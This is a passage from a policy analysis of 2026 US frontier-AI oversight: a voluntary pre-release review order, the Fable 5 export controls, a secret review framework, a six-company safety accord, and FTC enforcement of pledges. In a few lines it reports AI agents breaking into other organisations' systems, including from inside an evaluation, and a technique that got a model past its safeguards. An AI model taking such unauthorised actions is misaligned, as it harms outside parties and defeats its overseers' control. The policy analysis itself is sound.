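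The value of outside evaluation would depend heavily on its terms. The institute's reviewers noted that some outside testers already take payment from the developers they assess, which may discourage harsh findings. None of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues read promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish can warn its managers but not the public or a regulator. A company that dislikes the warnings can also end the arrangement, unless a contract or a law prevents it.

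## President Trump's June 2026 order on review before release

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier models. It lets developers show their most capable models to the government before release but does not require them to. The White House had become more cautious mainly because models were getting good at hacking. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that in April Anthropic had given its new Mythos Preview model only to selected government and technology partners, so that they could find and patch security flaws.

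### The draft Trump shelved in May

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony when it called the event off. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China.

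The May draft would have let developers give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before release. The June order cut this to 30 days. Press reports collected in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* suggested that the longer period would give the Pentagon time to secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws a new model might expose. But it could also have cost developers a lot of sales. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in early September, so a full 90-day preview could have lasted longer than the gap between two of its flagship models.

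Both versions of the order made review voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks still thought the draft was worth stopping, which suggests they doubted that companies could easily refuse. They may also have feared that a voluntary review would later become compulsory.

### How a model becomes "covered"

The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

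1. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking and other "advanced cyber capabilities", and set a threshold.
2. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether the model is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
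3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to give defenders of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, a head start.

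The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, so officials could see a model well over a month before the public does. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 15 October, it could give the government access on 1 September, 44 days before the public launch.

A developer that declines all this breaks no rule and faces no penalty under the order. Designating a model as covered creates no duties for its developer. If the developer does cooperate and the model turns out to be alarmingly good at hacking, the order gives officials no power to delay its release. The order sets a threshold for which models the government would like to examine, but none for which models are safe to release.

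Section 3(c) states explicitly that nothing in the section authorises "the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This only prevents officials from using section 3 to build a licensing system. Section 5 preserves any authority agencies have under other laws, including export controls. It also provides that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, which is a standard clause in executive orders. A company that felt officials had pressured it into a review therefore could not sue them for violating section 3(c).

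The order's tests are also narrower than Biden's definition of a dangerous model, which included help with biological weapons and evasion of human control. A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the threshold in Trump's order.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases before agencies had finished the framework.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government and others. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took both models offline. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic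 complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and said other public models could find the same flaws without any workaround. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the safety problem in return for lifting the controls, and hoped Fable would go back on general release. Anthropic then trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the end of the controls, Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along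 with staff to work with the government's evaluators and computing power for their tests. Some of this work had begun before June, but Anthropic described part of it as new.

On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company sent officials the names of customers and received feedback on them.

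OpenAI disliked the arrangement. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that government control over access should not become the "long-term default", and that it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests that OpenAI did not feel free to launch whenever it liked.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government's request may not explain the whole delay, because OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about misuse as a reason for a phased release and had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts.

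Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Yet about a week earlier, when the controls on Fable 5 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two statements can both be accurate, since Anthropic was under an export control and OpenAI was not, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models for more than two weeks.

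### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline was 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August White House staff went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The administration did not intend to publish it, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not require publication. Semafor reported that officials had nonetheless told companies they would promote the framework at a public event that month.

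Even the invited companies may not know the rules very well. They commented on a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they are relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

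According to the order's text, review is voluntary, access lasts up to 30 days and the NSA's director decides which models to cover. Almost everything else comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. A source later told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

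The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. If so, it is narrower than the order, which defines covered models by their cyber capabilities without mentioning whether they are open or closed. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the reviews, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for launch. Reviewing models at that stage would make the results more relevant to what the public gets, but would not cover the developer's own earlier use of them.

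According to the same report, the models would stay in high-security environments that log who has access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. Limiting their access would be significant, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside the company's own evaluation. But the order asks for protection against "insider-risk" when the government has access to a model, so the sentence may be about government employees.

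Axios also reported that the framework had no process for publicly disclosing incidents that models cause before release. A White House official replied only that the administration was still working with industry on implementation.

### Astra's review

The review of OpenAI's Astra is the best documented since August. Sam Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), published on 3 September, that the administration had reviewed the model, and he called the review a "productive process". He stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

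OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but there is no evidence that the review caused the delays. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes them to the company's work on protections against hacking and unauthorised actions by the model, and does not mention government review.

| Models | What the government did | Could the developer refuse? | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
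| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tested Fable's safeguards before launch, then imposed export controls | Not the export controls | Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview and ran tests | Formally, yes | Public launch 13 days after the preview began |
| Astra | Reviewed the model before release | Formally, yes | No known delay from the review |

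Both interventions that visibly affected access came before the framework was finished. The framework may have replaced improvised demands with a more orderly process, as both companies had wanted. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how long officials had Astra, what they tested and whether they asked for changes.

### The case against a secret rulebook

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules on AI, argued that the framework was the rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public, "not a handshake deal." "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the group wrote in a post that Nolan quotes.

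The administration has a reasonable case for keeping some details of the review secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the government worried about most. But these reasons don't apply to the number of officials involved, the length of a review or the way a company can dispute a finding. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not.

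Smaller developers that were not invited to the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about, and they worry that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Developers of open models may not be able to submit them at all. But companies outside the process can launch without waiting for the government, which may help them catch up. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

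Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, would rather have AI governance in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", than at the NSA. The government already has a civilian agency, CAISI, that tests models before release and tells the public about their capabilities. But in June Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on a White House directive that weakened CAISI. An intelligence agency is well placed to judge hacking tools because its staff know classified attack methods that CAISI's may not, but it also has good reasons not to publish its findings. Trahan could get most of what she wants if the NSA ran the secret tests and a civilian agency made the decisions and explained them.

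### Whether the review is licensing in fact

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, thinks the government has too much power over developers. On the day Trump signed the order, Thierer wrote of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could extend their control from security to other matters, including content. In August he told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

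Others had made similar arguments about the June interventions. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was using old powers as a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said that the United States had been running an informal licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan add that a company restricted under such a system has no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

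The Fable 5 case fits this description quite well. Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could sell its product again, and no published rule specified how resistant to misuse the product had to be. GPT-5.6 is a weaker example because OpenAI agreed to the restrictions, and Astra is weaker still. A licensing regime also normally covers everyone in the market, whereas this framework reportedly leaves out open models and may leave out many companies whose closed models are less advanced.

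Senator Bernie Sanders made the opposite criticism in June, when he said that the order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans".

### Toothless and coercive at once

Sanders and Thierer could both be right. The order sets no safety standard and gives officials no power to stop a dangerous release, as Sanders says. Thierer is concerned with whether a company can safely refuse to cooperate, which depends on what else the government can do to it.

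Export controls are one such threat, and the loss of government contracts is another. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label meant that the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The dispute shows that officials had penalised a company for one kind of refusal, but it was about how the military could use a model, so it does not show that they would punish a company for declining a review.

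In May officials were considering a plan that would require the Pentagon to test AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The plan would have explicitly tied testing to contracts, since a developer could have avoided the tests only by giving up those customers.

Cooperation also brings benefits that are harder to measure. Developers in the process help choose the trusted partners, meet the officials who will write future rules, and find out what worries them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and added: "China doesn't care about that." The same is true to some extent of an American developer that sells little to the government and publishes its weights.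 The pressure to cooperate is therefore strongest on large companies with federal customers, which also have the most to lose from a public scandal. Developers that care least about Washington's opinion feel it least, and some of them may take fewer precautions.

Cooperation also does not guarantee a developer protection from government action. Anthropic let officials test Fable's safeguards for weeks and still lost the model three days after launch. A review with legal force could give developers a decision they can rely on, but this one ends with advice and the possibility of an export control.

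Companies that fear stricter rules have another reason to take part, because a record of successful voluntary reviews would help them argue that Congress does not need to act. This reason probably matters less to Anthropic, which has asked for the rules to be "codified in strong regulation" and applied to all frontier developers.

A company could test Thierer's claim by declining a review and launching anyway, though large developers have little reason to do so. The process would look voluntary if nothing happened to the company, but like a licence if an export control or a cancelled contract followed.

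Congress could make review compulsory while limiting the government's discretion. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and launch plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine what a model could contribute to cyberattacks or to chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway, a protection that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had in June.

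## The September 2026 White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord leaves checks to the companies and to auditors they choose, whereas under the June order government officials examine some models before release if the developer agrees.

### Who wrote it and who signed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the House speaker, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who gathered support among the other executives. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before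 the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it.

The accord was signed about a week after the dinner, far less time than Congress needs to pass a bill. But a company that drafts its own obligations has little reason to include a penalty, and the other signatories would also have had to accept one.

Zuckerberg and Huang signed for their companies, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company rather than Sam Altman.

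Many of the 31 guests at the lunch did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* also lists the heads of Broadcom, another chipmaker, and Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Some of these companies have no frontier models to audit. It is harder to explain why Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, because both develop their own models and signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

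### The four layers

The signatories begin by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text in The Western Journal. They then describe four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biological threats and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
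2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the system, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The accord also covers training, whereas a review under the June order takes place shortly before release.

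None of the layers requires a company to hold back a model. The committee has to see that problems are "remediated", but the accord sets no deadline, so a company could release the model first and fix the problems later. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments. The day before the signing, OpenAI had cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, though no accord required it to.

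The design comes from finance. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that banks and public companies routinely rely on independent testing, because managers should not be the only ones to judge whether their own controls work. It also warns that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. An auditor could instead assess whatever safeguards a company is using that year.

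In finance, though, auditors must follow rules too. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit. Congress responded the next year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit and set up a board that inspects the firms and can fine or ban them. The act also made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, so that managers could not pick a lenient one.

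The accord contains no such rules. Managers may choose the auditor, and they may also be paying it for other work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that rules for his own profession would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Sullivan has a commercial interest in this, but the risk is real because a superficial audit is cheaper than a thorough one, and the public may never be able to tell which a company bought.

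The auditor's task is also narrow, because it covers only whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer decides to check 1 per cent of its agents' activity for signs of hacking, an auditor could confirm that it does so and give it a clean report, even though an agent could probably hack into a hospital's systems without anyone noticing. To prevent this, the accord would have to let the auditor assess whether the controls are good enough.

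A board committee could ask that question itself if its members were free to press managers for an answer, but the signatories did not define "independent". At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him. The business whose shareholders removed every independent director in breach of its CFIUS agreement paid $8.5 million, but a company that did the same under the accord would owe nothing.

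### Five questions for the accord

Whether a developer could break the accord depends on the passage. The former CFIUS official Connor Martin objected to the words "believe" and "should". Even firmer-sounding verbs, such as "implement" and "designate", only describe what the signatories think companies ought to do.

Even if the signatories' statement that they are "committed" turns the four layers into promises, a promise to have "robust" controls is hard to break. A company whose agent hacked a bank could reply that its controls were robust but had failed. The promises to have an outside auditor and a board committee are clearer, because a company either has them or does not. But the accord set no deadline, so a company without an auditor could always say it was still looking for one.

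The accord's firmest promise, that the signatories "will" hold regular meetings, is also the one most likely to cause them legal trouble. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Outsiders would struggle to verify whether companies were following the accord. The auditor and the internal team report to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to publish their findings or send them to the government. In 2023 the companies had at least promised public reports on their most significant new models. To score the accord as Wang and colleagues scored those earlier commitments, researchers would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to release. Business Standard's *US AI accord*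 adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so readers could not easily compare two companies' audits even if both were published.

The accord gives no official the authority to demand records or order a change. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. When reporters asked about models that are not used for good, he said "we are going to nab them" and mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Those agencies can pursue people who commit crimes with AI, but they cannot punish a company for failing to set up a board committee.

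The accord itself sets no penalty for a breach. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken promise as deception, and a company caught without an auditor could lose customers or face questions from Congress. The administration could also threaten export controls, as it showed in June with Anthropic's models. But hours before the accord appeared, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which makes such a threat less believable.

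Any signatory can leave the accord at any time, and none promised to give notice or reasons for doing so. The accord is a small improvement on the 2023 commitments, which contain a clause ending them once regulations arrive. It has no such clause, and the signatories describe their commitment as holding "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

### Executive Order 14434 and the Super Intelligence Force

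Trump signed two executive orders on the day of the accord. One set up America.gov, a website where a chatbot helps people find government services. The other, Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. It applies only as far as the law allows and does not require officials to change older regulations or contracts.

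The order imposes no obligations on AI companies. Crowell & Moring's lawyers note only that government contractors may have to get used to the new terms. They also cite a poll in which 53 per cent of respondents preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

As part of the accord, Trump's science adviser had to draft a legal definition of super intelligence by 28 November. If Congress adopted it, the definition could change which systems existing AI laws cover. A president cannot make that change by order because the present definition is in a statute.

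On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

Trump gave the Force 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities after consulting companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The Force's stated purpose is to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". An official who wanted to delay an American model for safety reasons would have to reconcile the delay with that purpose.

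Crowell & Moring describe an interagency body that coordinates, consults and reports. Nothing they describe would let it enter a company, compel an answer or stop a release. Its leaders have more power in their own jobs, since Ferguson's agency can investigate companies and the Pentagon, where Michael works, can decline to buy from them. But the accord gives these leaders no new powers, so they would have to use their existing ones under the laws that govern their agencies.

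### The dates agreed in December

Members of the administration's AI task force, presumably the Super Intelligence Force, met representatives of all six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. The White House then issued a statement with dates, which CNA (2026) quoted in a Reuters report.

| Layer of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
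| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for them | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have it meet and review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's dates address one objection to it, because they are simpler for critics to check than anything in the 2023 commitments. In October a company without an auditor could say that it was working on appointing one. If it still has none on 1 January 2027, it will have missed a date that it accepted and the White House published.

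The wording still varies in firmness. The companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and "committed" to minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to have the board committee meet in January. A firm date would have been most useful for the committee, because it is the part of the system that should make managers act on bad news. Under the current wording, a company could miss the January meeting and still truthfully say it had aimed to hold it.

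The deadlines are also in an odd order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. The auditor could spend January helping to write those standards, but it would then be judging the company against standards it had helped write. It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. The companies promised to develop standards together, which suggests a common minimum, but the word "internal" suggests that each may set its own.

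The accord sets no deadline for an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report a year later, or never give the auditor access to its most dangerous model. It might not have to hire anyone new, because several signatories already work with outside evaluators. Crowell & Moring also note that many developers already have internal safety teams, so some companies may be able to meet the December deadline by renaming existing arrangements.

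The public may not find out about a missed date either. If one of the six companies has no auditor on New Year's Day, it could publish its process for internal controls, which is all it agreed to announce, and leave out the auditor. It could also decline to name an auditor if a journalist asked. White House officials might know from their meetings, but the reported terms do not require them to publish which companies have complied, and the terms set no penalty for a company that has not.

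The Force's report is due about a day after the last of these deadlines and would be a natural place to publish such a list. Its four leaders would have to choose to include it, since Trump asked them for a report on AI in general. Congress could also find out by subpoenaing a company's contract with its auditor, which the new Democratic majorities can do from January. That would give them a specific question to ask at their first hearings.

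Several companies missed the Seoul commitments' deadline for publishing a safety policy and nobody penalised them, which suggests that a deadline alone has limited effect. The six American companies may do better because the group is small, its members deal with the administration constantly, and reporters will be watching.

### A starting point, or a substitute for a law

Rugaber and colleagues reported that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was uneasy about putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to get worse as models improve.

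In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's text supports his objection, because each company decides how strong its controls should be and the auditor checks only whether they work as the company intended. A stronger penalty would not solve this problem, because a company that sets itself an easy standard will seldom break it.

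The accord's defenders do not claim that it is complete. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, and noted that innovation includes finding ways to make models safer. According to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026), Musk said the executives had agreed to grade "each other's homework", which he thought much better than each company grading its own. However, the text provides for outside auditors, not for companies to inspect their competitors. Independent auditors would be better than peer grading, since competitors could agree to grade one another generously.

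The defenders' best argument is that the accord could become law. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act already contains many of the same principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. Once six companies have auditors and board committees, a law requiring both would cost them little more, and they might welcome one that imposed the same costs on rivals that never signed. Lawmakers could also learn from the first audits what a law should require.

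But the accord could equally help companies argue that no law is needed. Duball calls it a stopgap and reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Johnson, whose dinner conversation with Zuckerberg led to the accord, said that technology had made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". On the day of the signing, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's attempt to pass an AI safety bill without a recorded vote. The White House had also called the 2023 commitments a first step, but more than three years later Congress has not followed them with legislation.

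Amodei seemed to agree that the accord had not settled much. After the lunch, he said that the mechanism for addressing the technology's "very real risks" was "still under discussion". Signatories who want the accord to lead to a law can support a bill in 2027 that makes the four layers compulsory for every frontier developer and lets someone other than the company decide whether its controls are good enough.

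## Enforcing promises through existing law

The White House accord sets no penalties, but its signatories are subject to existing laws, including those against misleading the public. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has argued that the accord is the kind of pledge the agency could enforce. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies made a similar point after the signing. If they are right, a company is free not to make a promise but takes a legal risk if it breaks one.

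### How a broken promise can lead to a fine

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, and it has used this power against many companies that broke their own privacy policies. Its dealings with Facebook show how the process works:

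1. Facebook promised users that they could limit who saw their information.
2. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken this promise, for example by letting apps see information that users had restricted to their friends.
3. Facebook settled without paying a fine. It accepted a 20-year order not to misrepresent its privacy practices and to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years.
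4. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue in the previous year.

Facebook paid for breaking the order rather than the original promise, eight years after the FTC first accused it. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that the agency's investigations can result in civil penalties. But in an ordinary deception case, the FTC usually has to obtain an order and catch the company violating it before it can seek penalties. It can sometimes win refunds for consumers, though the Supreme Court made this harder in 2021 by ruling out the legal route the agency had used most.

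In 2025, the maximum penalty for violating an order was just over $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. A developer that was ordered to employ an auditor and went 100 days without one could owe about $5.3 million.

### A clear promise and a vague one

On 3 December the accord's six signatories each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. If one of them never does, the FTC could quote the promise from the White House's statement and demand to see the company's contract with an auditor. If there is no contract, the only real dispute would be whether the promise mattered to consumers.

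The company could argue that it had made the promise to the president, and that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its developer's audits. The FTC could answer by quoting signatories such as Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the labs' technology, according to The Western Journal. The agency also presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers. The case would be stronger if the company told customers in February that an outside auditor was checking its models when none was, because that would be a false statement about the present rather than just an unfulfilled plan.

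If the same company had "robust internal controls", as the accord recommends, and one of its agents hacked a bank, the FTC would have to establish what consumers understood by "robust" and then show that the controls fell short. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, pointed out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the accord neither defines "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them. The company could present a long list of precautions and an expert who considered them robust. A court might also decide that the phrase was too general for anyone to rely on.

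The FTC sometimes pursues companies over vague promises. The hotel company Wyndham had promised "commercially reasonable" protection for customers' data, and the FTC sued it after hackers broke into its systems three times. The agency alleged that Wyndham had failed to use firewalls and had left easily guessed passwords in place. Wyndham settled in 2015 without a fine. Security experts already agreed that a large company needs firewalls, but there is much less agreement about the minimum precautions for testing a frontier model.

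A vague standard also causes trouble when the FTC writes its order. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have "reasonable" data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to maintain "robust" AI controls could fail for the same reason. The agency would have to write the detailed standards that the accord lacks.

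### The limits of an order not to deceive

Sceptics of the FTC route reply to Chilson that the usual first remedy is an order not to deceive people again. A developer that falsely claimed to have an auditor could comply with a basic order of this kind by hiring one or by dropping the claim. Deception law protects people who rely on a company's statements. It does not require a company to be careful if it never claimed to be, so a developer that fears the FTC may promise less.

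Companies can also withdraw a promise before they break it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and published its reasons, so it would be hard to argue that it misled anyone about its later conduct.

However, an order can contain more than the reply implies. The FTC made Facebook hire outside assessors in 2012, and the 2019 settlement added an independent privacy committee of the board. Those are two of the accord's four layers, but with penalties for non-compliance. Even so, the outside assessors provided little protection. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that time that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on its users.

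An order also depends on the agency's willingness to bring a case. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to keep America ahead in AI. According to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would shut out competitors. But he and Trump have said they will strictly enforce existing laws, and the Force is considering how liability law could hold AI companies accountable.

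### Investors, injured people and government buyers

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can fine it. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the commission's charges that, after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. The anti-fraud rules cover companies that sell shares to the public, such as Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, and also cover private sales of shares. Investors usually have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. They also struggle to win suits over vague promises. In 2017 an appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated its ethics code, partly because such codes are "inherently aspirational".

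In a negligence suit, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A jury may treat a company's pledge as evidence of what the company thought necessary, though the pledge does not settle what reasonable care is. If six developers have promised outside audits, a seventh will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical.

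Plaintiffs already use public assurances in this way. In a suit over GPT-4o and a user's mental health, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, who answered a safety researcher's criticism by saying that OpenAI had more to do and was "committed to doing it". It then alleges that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing. The assurance helps the plaintiff argue that OpenAI knew about the danger. But he still has to prove that the chatbot harmed him, and nobody can bring such a suit over a risky test that injured no one.

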